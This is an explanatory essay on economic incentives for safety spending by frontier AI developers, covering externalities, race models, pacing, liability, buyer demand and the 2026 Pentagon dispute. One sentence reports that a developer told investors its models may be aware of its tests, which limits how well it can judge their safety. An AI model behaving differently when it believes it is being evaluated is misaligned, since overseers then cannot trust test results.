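# Incentives for safer AI development: what private actors can change and what needs collective or democratic action

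## What does an AI developer gain and lose by spending on safety?

Private companies train the most capable general-purpose AI systems, which write text and software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. These companies decide how thoroughly to test a new model, how fast to train the next one and when to put it on sale. They make these decisions under commercial pressure because they need customers, investors and scarce staff. But many of the harms that a badly tested model could do would fall on people outside these groups. Economists, lawyers and AI researchers have therefore asked what would make caution profitable and who could bring that about.

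A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable of these models. The research organisation Epoch AI names OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta as the best-resourced, and estimates that the five together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, covers these five as well as Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek from China and Mistral from Europe. Seven outside experts graded the nine companies' safety practices on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

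### What safety spending consists of

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes the usual safety measures. Developers test models for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks. They employ red teams, people who look for ways to make a model misbehave or to get round its safeguards. They vet and monitor users, close the accounts of criminals, and release some models to a small group first. They also work on security against attackers and research how to make models behave as intended. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) also counts a company's willingness to postpone a release or abandon a project as part of responsible development.

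Outsiders know little about what safety work costs AI developers. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic called its safety efforts "resource-intensive" in the prospectus for its share sale but did not disclose the amount. The company has instead published how it allocates computing power, one of three measures in its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In one week of July 2026, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development went to safety, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic considers the estimate conservative and notes that some safety research needs skilled people more than computing power.

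Anthropic's accounts give a rough upper limit on what its safety computing cost. The company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Six per cent of the $8.95 billion is about $540 million. If the July week was typical, safety computing cost less than this, because part of the $8.95 billion paid for running models for customers. The estimate does not include salaries.

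The cost of delay is harder to estimate, and it may be the largest. Revenue of $16.3 billion in half a year is about $90 million a day. If a new model would raise sales by 10%, each week of extra testing forgoes about $63 million. The 10% is an assumption, but Anthropic told investors that new models drive its revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier. A company that arrives first can also secure scarce chips, data and researchers, and can win customers who later find it hard to switch. Askell and colleagues caution that followers sometimes do better, because they can copy the leader's research and learn more about the market before they commit. The cost of a delay depends heavily on what rivals do meanwhile, which is the subject of race models.

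### When a company stops spending

A short formula captures the decision. Let s be the amount that a company spends on safety, with the cost of delay included. Let p(s) be the probability of a serious accident, which falls as s rises. Let H be the total harm in dollars if the accident happens, and f the share of that harm that the company itself bears through lost sales, repairs, damages and fines. The company's expected cost is s + p(s)fH. It keeps spending as long as another dollar saves it more than a dollar of its own expected loss, and it stops where

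−p′(s)fH = 1.

Here p′(s) is the change in probability per extra dollar, a negative number, hence the minus sign. For society as a whole the right stopping point includes everyone's losses:

−p′(s)H = 1.

The two conditions differ only in f. When f is below one, the company stops too early.

Suppose an accident would do $100 billion of harm, and a safety measure would cut its probability from 2% to 1%. The measure would prevent $1 billion of expected harm, but a company that bears a tenth of the harm would save only $100 million. If the measure costs the company $500 million, the company would lose $400 million on balance, even though society would gain $500 million. Managers who look only at profit will reject the measure, even if they calculate correctly.

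To calculate how far short the company falls, suppose the probability of the accident is $10 million divided by s, the amount it spends on safety, so that doubling the spending halves the risk.

| Spending on safety | Probability of accident | Expected harm to everyone | Company's total expected cost | Society's total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $316 million | 3.16% | $3.16 billion | $632 million | $3.48 billion |
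| $500 million | 2% | $2 billion | $700 million | $2.5 billion |
| $1 billion | 1% | $1 billion | $1.1 billion | $2 billion |

The company's cost is lowest when it spends $316 million on safety, while society's cost is lowest when the company spends $1 billion. With this curve, a company that bears a tenth of the harm spends a little under a third of the amount that is best for society, which leaves the risk about three times as high as it would be at that amount. Spending grows with the square root of f, the share of the harm the company bears, so the gap narrows slowly as f rises. A company that bore a quarter of the harm would still spend half of what it should.

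The curve is an illustration, though economists use similar ones. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) assumes that accident costs fall as a power of the amount of safety training data, in line with how researchers have found that models improve with more data. The model covers only lower-impact errors, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, and not catastrophes. Nobody has a measured curve for catastrophes, and Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. The formula is therefore a better guide to the direction of the error than to its size. A developer can also spend too little because it underestimates p(s), even if it bears all of the harm.

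The fraction f varies with the harm. It may be close to one for a small fault that mostly annoys paying customers. But a company cannot lose more than it has, so if a company worth $100 billion causes $1 trillion of harm, f cannot exceed a tenth, whatever a court orders. Askell and colleagues expect this limit to make companies give too little weight to the worst outcomes.

People also care about more than profit. Managers and engineers who care what happens to strangers will act as though f were higher than it is. Askell and colleagues analyze pure profit-seeking as a worst case, but do not find it plausible as a description. Two recent decisions give some support to the view that developers care about more than profit. Anthropic delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express, and OpenAI held back a new model after poor results in safety evaluations,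 according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Both decisions were costly, but an unsafe release would also have hurt the companies' own business, so the delays do not show how much the companies cared about strangers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the public prospectus, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks Anthropic plays down to investors its willingness to pay real costs for safety.

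### Where profit and safety agree

Much safety work pays for itself. Customers want models that follow instructions and do not invent facts or leak data, and accidents cost the developer money directly. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that it might have to withdraw, retrain or modify models already in use "at significant expense". An analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* expects a failure to hurt the company's finances through legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployments or lost trust among business customers.

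Tsoy analyzes how such costs pass from one company to another, using the example of competing travel agencies that each offer customers a chatbot. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice about cancellations damages the agency's reputation, so the agencies will pay for a safer one. The developer can therefore charge more for a safer chatbot, even if nobody blames the developer for the bad advice. But the developer gets only part of the benefit and may invest less in safety than would be best for the industry. This result is theoretical and concerns errors that the buyer notices and suffers from.

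Anthropic told investors that it believes "the market will reward" reliable and secure systems. It also told them, according to Wang and Soni, that the returns on its safety investments are unclear.

### Why the market stops short

Bengio and colleagues write that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that a company that holds a model back for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious one. Economists would recognise several distinct market failures here, which call for different remedies.

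The first is the externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. It is the main reason f is below one. When someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a person without consent, the victim bears the harm, and neither the user nor the developer pays for it in the price of the system. Future generations, who may inherit the results of a serious failure, cannot bargain or sue. In *The limits of liability*, the legal scholar Weil (2024) considers externality the primary market failure in AI risk. Remedies have to raise f, and damages, fines and taxes can all do so. A contract between developer and customer is a weak remedy because the victim is not a party to it. Damages also have gaps. Weil doubts that anyone would have a legal claim if AI were used to interfere with an election.

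A separate problem is that safety research is largely a public good. Developers can use a published method without paying for it or leaving less of it for others, and a useful idea is hard to keep secret. If a method cost $300 million to discover and would spare each of five developers $100 million in expected losses, it would be worth $500 million to them together, but none would pay for it alone. Making developers pay for harm does not solve this, because even a company that paid for all the harm its own models did (f equal to one) would not count its rivals' accidents when deciding what to spend. Weil proposes prizes, public subsidies and philanthropy as remedies. Companies can also share the cost of a project, as Askell and colleagues recommend.

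A careful developer also earns nothing extra if customers cannot tell it from a careless one, because they will pay both the same. Askell and colleagues compare AI to aviation software, which passengers cannot inspect. Developers know which safety problems came up in training and how a model did in internal tests, but they keep much of this inside the company. The Future of Life Institute found that public reassurances from leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation, and it concluded that stated commitments are an "unreliable proxy" for practice. Even developers may not know how safe their models are. Anthropic told investors that its models may be aware of its tests, which limits how well it can judge their safety.

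Disclosure, independent testing, grades and certificates address this failure. Buyers can also learn from accidents, which works tolerably when faults are small and frequent but not when the first one is catastrophic. But better information mainly helps buyers protect themselves, so a customer who knows that a model endangers only other people may still buy it.

### Who can change the calculation

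A lever is any arrangement that changes what a developer gains or loses by acting more safely. Some levers raise f, some make safety work cheaper or more effective, and some let buyers reward that work. Levers also differ in who can use them.

Private actors can influence AI developers without any public authority. A buyer can refuse a contract, an investor can withhold money, an employee can resign, an insurer can charge more for a risky practice, and a donor can pay for research. A developer can also bind itself. Anthropic has promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing access inside the company. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will do this whatever its rivals do.

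The same prospectus, as he reads it, treats pacing (deliberately slowing AI training or release so that safety work can keep up) as a collective step that the whole industry must take or nobody will. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of a slowdown or pause, but the Future of Life Institute notes that each made it conditional on well-resourced companies in several countries, including China and the United States, stopping at the same time on terms that others could verify.

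Democratic levers, such as statutes, taxes, fines and treaties, rest on public authority that answers to voters. Governments can use them against a company's will. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 on national security grounds, days after the model's public release.

Several important ways to change AI developers' incentives combine private and public action. Courts are public bodies and apply public law, but in civil cases a private plaintiff usually has to start the suit, and can settle it. Companies choose whether to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but those that sign use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, a statute they cannot opt out of.

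## Why do companies that want safety still race?

A company that delays a release loses more if its rivals go ahead than if they also wait. So all the companies might prefer that the whole industry be careful, yet each cuts corners on safety because it expects the others to. Economists call this a collective action problem. Several have modelled it for AI, and they disagree about whether greater danger would make companies slow down.

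### Trading safety for a lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Precautions therefore slow a team down, and a weaker team can overtake a stronger one by taking more risk. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

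A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, even their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

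se/µ = 1/n, or s = µ/(en).

If µ/(en) is more than one, teams choose complete safety. At this point no team can do better by changing its own choice alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Teams choose differently if they know their own capability, or everyone's. With µ set at 2, the formulas in the paper give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
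|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, more teams, more enmity between them and more information generally raise the risk or leave it unchanged. More information raises the risk because a leading team that sees a rival close behind drops precautions to stay ahead. But if teams know only their own capability and precautions slow them only slightly, adding teams makes the race safer, because only weak teams skip precautions and a weak team rarely beats many others.

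The result about information also does not always hold. The later model in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* shows that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead is likely to decide the race. Otherwise, public knowledge reduces the danger on balance, because companies often discover that they are too far apart for racing to be worthwhile.

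### Five things that make cooperation easier

Askell and colleagues set out the choice between two companies as a comparison of expected payoffs. Let p be the probability, in one company's eyes, that its rival will develop AI responsibly. The company will do the same if

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d.

Here a is its payoff if both are careful, b if it alone is careful, c if only the rival is, and d if neither is. Five factors make the inequality easier to satisfy:

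- high trust, which means a higher p;
- shared upside, a larger gain when both are careful (a);
- low exposure, a smaller loss for a company that is careful alone (b);
- low advantage, a smaller gain from exploiting a careful rival (c);
- shared downside, a worse result when both are careless (d).

Suppose, for illustration, that a company's payoff is 10 if it and its rival are both careful (a), 2 if only it is careful (b), 12 if only it is careless (c) and 5 if both are careless (d). The company then does better by being careless whatever its rival does, so trusting the rival to be careful doesn't change its choice. If customers avoid a careless company when they have a careful alternative, and c falls to 8 as a result, the company will be careful if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to be careful. If customers also pay extra to a company that is careful alone, so that b rises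 to 4, that threshold falls to one in three.

Many industries reward speed without a collapse in safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that courts, regulators and customers already make companies pay for much of the harm they do. They also point out that companies find it easier to cooperate when they deal with each other repeatedly, because each can respond to what the other did. But AI might advance so fast that companies effectively choose only once whether to cooperate.

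### When companies can pace each other

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies over time. At every moment, each company chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing at full speed). Its capability is the total of its past progress. Safety, the level of capability the world can handle without danger, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1, so a company that keeps racing will eventually exceed it.

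There is no risk while the more capable company stays at or below the safety threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time. The rate at which disasters happen, called the hazard, never falls as the gap grows and may rise. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. A model that is already too capable stays dangerous until safety catches up, so a pause does not remove the danger at once.

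A company's profit rises at a rate α with its own progress and falls at a smaller rate β with its rival's. Neither company counts anyone else's losses. If they did, pacing would be easier to sustain.

The reasoning is simplest when the hazard is the same everywhere above the threshold. If both companies race instead of keeping level with safety, each one's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the rival is going to race anyway, a company that keeps to the safe speed gives up more, (1 − g)α, because it falls behind. Companies weigh these gains against the hazard, which leads to three cases:

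| Hazard | What the companies can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| Between the two values | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not all-out racing |

Suppose, for illustration, that a company's own progress at full speed adds 30% a year to its profit, its rival's progress takes away 20%, and safety advances at half of full speed. The boundaries are then hazards of 5% and 15% a year. Two companies that care only about profit would race as long as the annual risk of losing everything is no more than 5%. Above 15%, the leading company gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does.

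Between these values both companies would rather pace, but neither can make that happen alone. Fudenberg and Koh give an example of a company with a narrow lead. If it slows until its rival catches up and then has to race after all, its future profits are worth 0.340 for each unit of its initial profit. If it races from the start, they are worth 0.345, so it races. Both companies can stay at the safe speed if each paces as long as the other does and threatens to race forever once either breaks away. The threat is credible in this middle range because racing is the best reply to a rival that races.

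A higher hazard, more patient companies and faster progress on safety all favour pacing. Faster progress on safety helps because companies that keep level with it can grow almost as quickly as those that race. But when the hazard rises in proportion to the gap between capability and safety, racing can persist even if safety advances almost as fast as the companies can. Pacing is also easier to start early, because once capability is far ahead of safety, the leader would have to give up growth and remain in danger for a long time while safety catches up.

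All this assumes that each company can see what the other is doing, but a company's best model is often unreleased. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag before rivals can observe progress. A company that secretly races builds up a lead before its rival can respond, and keeps it even if the rival then races too. Below the lower boundary, pacing fails at any lag, and above the upper one it can survive any lag. Between the two, pacing can survive lags only up to a maximum length. For the illustrative companies above, with future profits discounted at 15% a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a maximum of about one year when the hazard is 6% and nearly six years when it is 10%.

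Secrecy makes matters worse here, whereas ignorance made the race safer in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The results differ because teams in the model choose only once, so a team that learns a rival is close can respond only by taking more risk. Companies that can keep adjusting their speed can use the same information to check that a rival is holding back. But information about rivals helps only if companies have something to gain from pacing.

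### Does a greater danger slow the race?

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it does not. He considers two players on the point of deploying an AI so powerful that the first to succeed takes everything. Let V be the value of the AI, I the cost of deploying it, π the probability that it is safe, and D the loss to each player from a disaster. The player that deploys first can expect

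πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the other can expect −(1 − π)D. The disaster appears in both payoffs, so it drops out of the comparison. A player will deploy whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose an AI is worth $50 billion, costs $10 billion to deploy and has an even chance of being safe, and a disaster would cost each company $100 billion. A company that deploys first expects to lose $35 billion, while one that waits and lets its rival deploy expects to lose $50 billion. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but each prefers to go first. Going first would still be better by $15 billion if the disaster were ten times as costly. In the earlier formula for safety spending, a careful company avoids the harm, but here it also suffers any disaster its rival causes.

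Concern for safety can even speed up the race. If a company believes its own AI has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's only 50%, it has an extra reason to go first, worth a tenth of D. The companies that fear a disaster most would then hurry most. Tan notes that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have each used a belief like this to justify taking part in the race, though their companies cannot all be the safest.

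Tan disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh about whether restraint makes anyone safer. Tan assumes that somebody will deploy, and compares leading with following. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard depends on the most capable AI, so a leader that slows down reduces the danger for everyone. Tan accepts that a high risk could make restraint stable if companies chose before the race was under way, as Abraham, Kavner and Moon found in 2025. His argument seems strongest for a last-minute decision to deploy, and weaker for the years of development before it, when a company can still see and respond to what its rivals do.

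### How much of the race comes from the prize?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure the motives separately by modeling three companies that each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The model covers a "takeoff period", from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Slower research leaves more time to learn about safety, and a catastrophe at any company wipes out all three.

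Gan asks how much accumulated hazard a month's delay must remove before a company will accept it. In his baseline the answer is about 8.3 percentage points, which has three parts:

- 0.25 for discounting, because a later profit is worth less than an earlier one;
- 0.50 for the hazard imposed on others, because each company counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds for the industry;
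- 7.5 for the contest, because a company that arrives later is less likely to win the commercial prize.

A rule that set one pace for all three companies would have to overcome only the 0.25, since some company wins the prize whatever the common pace. The difference is very large:

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
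| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, no reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all companies | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule in this table almost stops capability research, even though it maximises only the companies' joint profits and leaves out everyone else's losses.

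These figures describe a scenario, not the actual industry. The 18 months and the 75% come from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts. Gan assumed that racing companies would use half their computing power for capability research, then set the strength of competition to produce that result. The 7.5 therefore follows largely from his assumptions.

The split also depends on which motive is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. If companies first start to count all the hazard they cause, removing the contest closes only 39% of it. The contest's average share is 65%, but it falls to 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, so which motive matters more depends on how dangerous AI is.

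In the model, a company that slows down alone does little to reduce the risk. If one company adopts the pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut their research only from 50% to 35% of computing power. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as the one a rule for all three would bring.

An industry accord that covers safety checks but not speed, such as the White House accord of September 2026, does not slow the race in this model either. Suppose such an accord led every company to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%. The risk would fall from 75% to 54%, and the companies would offset part of the benefit by raising the share used for capability research to 75%. With the same safety share and a common limit on speed, the risk would be 4%.

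### People and language models in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had about 340 people play a racing game in pairs. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. A Safe move earned 1 point against a Safe opponent and 0.6 against an Unsafe one, while an Unsafe move earned 2.4 against a Safe opponent and 2 against an Unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

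The player in front at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared them. But a winner could also lose everything. The chance of this was the share of the winner's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The researchers predicted in advance that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, and that players' general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%.

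The payoffs may help explain this. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins by half a step and has only a 10% chance of losing everything, even when the maximum risk is 90%. That player's expected score is about 99 points. A small lead was worth so much that the maximum risk hardly affected the decision to choose Unsafe once.

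Players responded more to each other's moves. After an opponent chose Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round nearly doubled, and players who began with Unsafe tended to keep choosing it. The researchers looked for these patterns after their predictions had failed, so the evidence is weaker than a confirmed prediction.

The evidence that falling behind leads to risk-taking is weaker still, despite the paper's title. After both players had chosen Safe, those further ahead were less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. The game also has no shared catastrophe, since a winner's setback does not harm the loser. It tests how people respond to rivalry, but it cannot show whether a shared danger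 would restrain them.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and 73% to 83% for the three Gemini models. The researchers sorted the games into eleven patterns of play. People showed all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 showed only two.

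Such scores probably do not reveal a strategy. Pham and colleagues quizzed a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the game. It correctly recalled the rules 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. Language models are therefore poor stand-ins for executives in this kind of research.

### How far the assumptions hold

Fudenberg and Koh study two companies with the same profit function, but Epoch AI counts five leading developers. With five, a company that holds back has to watch four others, any of which can restart the race. Gan's results also worsen as companies join, though he assumes each newcomer has as much computing power as the others. If each company adds its own hazard instead of taking a share of a fixed total, he finds that each may do less capability research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases he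 calculated.

A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows where the safety threshold lies, whereas Fudenberg and Koh assume that both companies can see it and agree on the hazard above it. In the illustration above, a company that put the hazard at 4% a year would race, while one that put it at 10% would pace if it trusted its rival to do the same. Two companies with identical motives could therefore end up racing because they interpret the same evidence differently.

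Fudenberg and Koh also treat progress on safety as outside developers' control, and the companies in Gan's race model cannot choose how much to spend on safety. In reality, a developer can do more safety research, which might let it move faster without adding danger.

In Gan's model, the risk depends heavily on how much a head start is worth. If it counts for half as much as in the baseline, racing companies spend 8% of their computing power on capability research instead of 50%, and the risk falls from 75% to 49%. If it counts for twice as much, the risk rises to 81%. Askell and colleagues doubt that going first is always an advantage, and add that the race may have no end point. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies race even without a final prize when the hazard is low, because a company earns more profit every day that it is more capable than its rival.

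### What an intervention would have to change

Armstrong and colleagues want fewer teams, and want each team to mind losing less. They suggest mergers, joint projects and shared technology, and steering research towards methods where dropping precautions gains little speed. Tan proposes that the winner share the prize, which also makes coming second less frightening. He adds that a disaster deters a company only if the company would lose more by causing it than as a bystander. He therefore proposes making the company that deploys the AI liable, and calculates that the liability would have to reach twice the loss that each player suffers. The threat of liability has to deter companies in advance, because a disaster may leave nobody to collect the money.

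Changing expectations may be enough where the hazard lies in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, because companies there already prefer pacing and mainly need to know that their rivals are doing it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators, who could report on unreleased models and so shorten the time in which a company can cheat. When companies think the hazard is low, inspection will not make them pace, so an intervention has to change what they earn from speed or what they lose in a disaster. Askell and colleagues' five factors lead to a similar conclusion, that trust helps only if a company would want to be careful when its rival is careful.

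The experiment suggests acting early, before one company's risky move prompts another's, although the evidence for this is thin.

Gan finds two changes that would slow racing companies to the common pace. One is for every company to publish its capability findings immediately, so that nobody can get ahead. He admits that real publication comes late, leaves things out and reaches foreign rivals. The other is a binding limit on capability research for every company. A voluntary promise to keep to that limit would not last, because each company would gain by breaking it.

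## Can buyers make safety pay?

Customers could reduce the pressure on developers to race by avoiding careless ones and paying more for careful ones. Whether they do either depends largely on what they themselves lose when a model fails.

### Why businesses pay for a safer model

Many buyers of AI are businesses that build a model into their own products, so its mistakes cost them money. Tsoy, who used the example of travel agencies with chatbots, models one AI provider and several competing firms. They act in this order:

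1. The provider chooses how much safety training to do.
2. It bargains with each firm separately over a fee for access.
3. Each firm chooses how much safety training to add, using its own data.
4. The firms compete for customers.

A firm's cost for each unit it sells, before the access fee, is

a + b/N^β.

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the extra cost of accidents with only basic safety training, N is the amount of useful safety data, and β measures how quickly more data reduces accidents. N equals k + n^ρ, where k is the firm's own data and n is the provider's. ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data helps less with a particular firm's task.

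Let A be the profit a firm loses when its unit cost rises by one, and λ the price of one more piece of data. The firm adds data until

N = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

If β is 1 and accidents become four times as expensive, the firm doubles its safety data.

Competition raises this spending above the level that would maximise the whole industry's profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it expands and takes sales from its rivals. The firm gains from those sales, but the industry doesn't, because its rivals lose them. Suppose there are five firms, β is 1, and their products are halfway between unrelated and identical. Under Tsoy's formulas, each firm then aims for about 53% more safety data than would be best for the industry's profit, but about 3% less than would be best if customers' gains from the product also counted.

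However, more competition does not always increase safety, because it also shrinks each firm's sales and profits, so each has less to gain from reducing its costs. With the same numbers, each firm in a market of five aims for about 17% less safety data than each firm in a market of two, unless the provider already supplies more than the firms would choose.

### Why the provider may do too little

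Firms pay more for a safer model, but bargaining leaves the provider with only part of the benefit from its safety training. If ρ is 0.5 and firms still do some safety training of their own, the formulas imply that a provider that charges a flat subscription and receives half the benefit uses only about a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. The firms make up the difference, so their products are just as safe, but they waste money because each firm repeats similar work. If the provider does all the safety training, any shortfall makes the products less safe.

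The firms would gain by jointly paying the provider to do more safety work. But they bargain separately, and each would like the others to pay for training that benefits them all. Tsoy suggests that a government could subsidise the provider's safety work and recover some of the money by taxing the firms that benefit.

In the model, if a regulator moves part of the existing liability from the firms to the provider, the provider raises its fees and nobody's safety spending changes. In an informal extension with several providers, competition lowers the fees but still doesn't change safety spending.

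### The harms that buyers leave out

Tsoy excludes catastrophes and considers only errors that fall steadily as training data grows. The calculations also assume that accidents cost a firm little compared with its business and that no firm drives another out of the market, neither of which would hold in a catastrophe.

Another, simpler reason not to rely on demand to prevent catastrophes is that the cost b includes only what the firm itself loses, through its reputation or fines. A company that sells tax advice through a chatbot will pay for a model that makes fewer tax mistakes, because its customers will leave if the advice is wrong. But if the same model helps a criminal attack a hospital's computers, the tax company loses nothing, so it has no commercial reason to pay for a safeguard against such attacks. It may prefer a model without the safeguard if the safeguard sometimes blocks ordinary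 requests.

Buyers pay to avoid harms that they suffer themselves, but they pay to prevent harms to strangers only if a law, a public scandal or their own conscience gives them a reason to.

### What customers say they want

Studies of consumers mostly look at protections for the consumers themselves. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants could bid for a label guaranteeing that their data would not leak. The average bid was close to the amount that made economic sense, and people who used personalised AI tended to bid more. A real certificate would probably be worth less to them, because it can rarely guarantee that nothing will go wrong.

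Other studies show that people value safety but dislike paying. *Women’s Preferences and Willingness to Pay for AI Chatbots in Women’s Health* (2025) asked 957 women from a hospital in Hebei, China, to choose between hypothetical health chatbots. They preferred chatbots that were accurate, protected their privacy and cost nothing. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to say they would pay for an AI service, but trust did not reliably predict how much those willing to pay would spend. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25%. About 44% said they would keep their plan, while the rest said they would downgrade, switch to a competitor or stop using AI tools. A developer that raised prices to cover safety work could lose many of these customers.

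Business buyers put more weight on security. In Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI*, 48% of the largest companies that had recently changed their AI tools gave security, privacy or data governance as a major reason. About as many named quality, and fewer than half as many named lower cost. The analyst firm Futurum also found that buyers ranked data handling and privacy controls above price. These findings fit Tsoy's model, since a leak of company data hurts the company that bought the system. But surveys may understate how much price matters. Some companies were looking for cheaper models in 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*.

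Demand can also reward a developer for removing safeguards. The Decision Lab's *Ethical AI as a Market Differentiator* argues that safety can be a selling point but acknowledges that many executives seem to expect the opposite. It cites OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's announcement that adults would be able to use ChatGPT for erotic content and emotional relationships, which the company had previously banned.

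None of these studies measured whether customers would pay to protect strangers. A dispute in early 2026 offers some indirect evidence.

### Did customers reward Anthropic's refusal?

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Anthropic lost its contract on 27 February, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon the next day. Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States that same day, while some social media users called for a boycott of ChatGPT, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026).

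*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) measured the reaction with data from the app-tracking company Sensor Tower. US uninstalls of ChatGPT almost quadrupled on the Saturday and averaged about three times the usual rate over four days. Claude's daily US downloads roughly doubled in two days, and on 2 March they exceeded ChatGPT's for the first time. Claude's revenue from in-app subscriptions also jumped, so some people paid to switch.

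ChatGPT still lost few of its users. Its daily US audience was only 2% smaller than a week before, and its mobile audience was 60 times Claude's. *Bregman makes a decent case for boycotting Chat GPT* reports that the boycott campaign claimed more than 1.2 million participants. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* estimates that 10 million people would be about 1% of ChatGPT's users, so even if every participant left, ChatGPT would lose roughly one user in 800.

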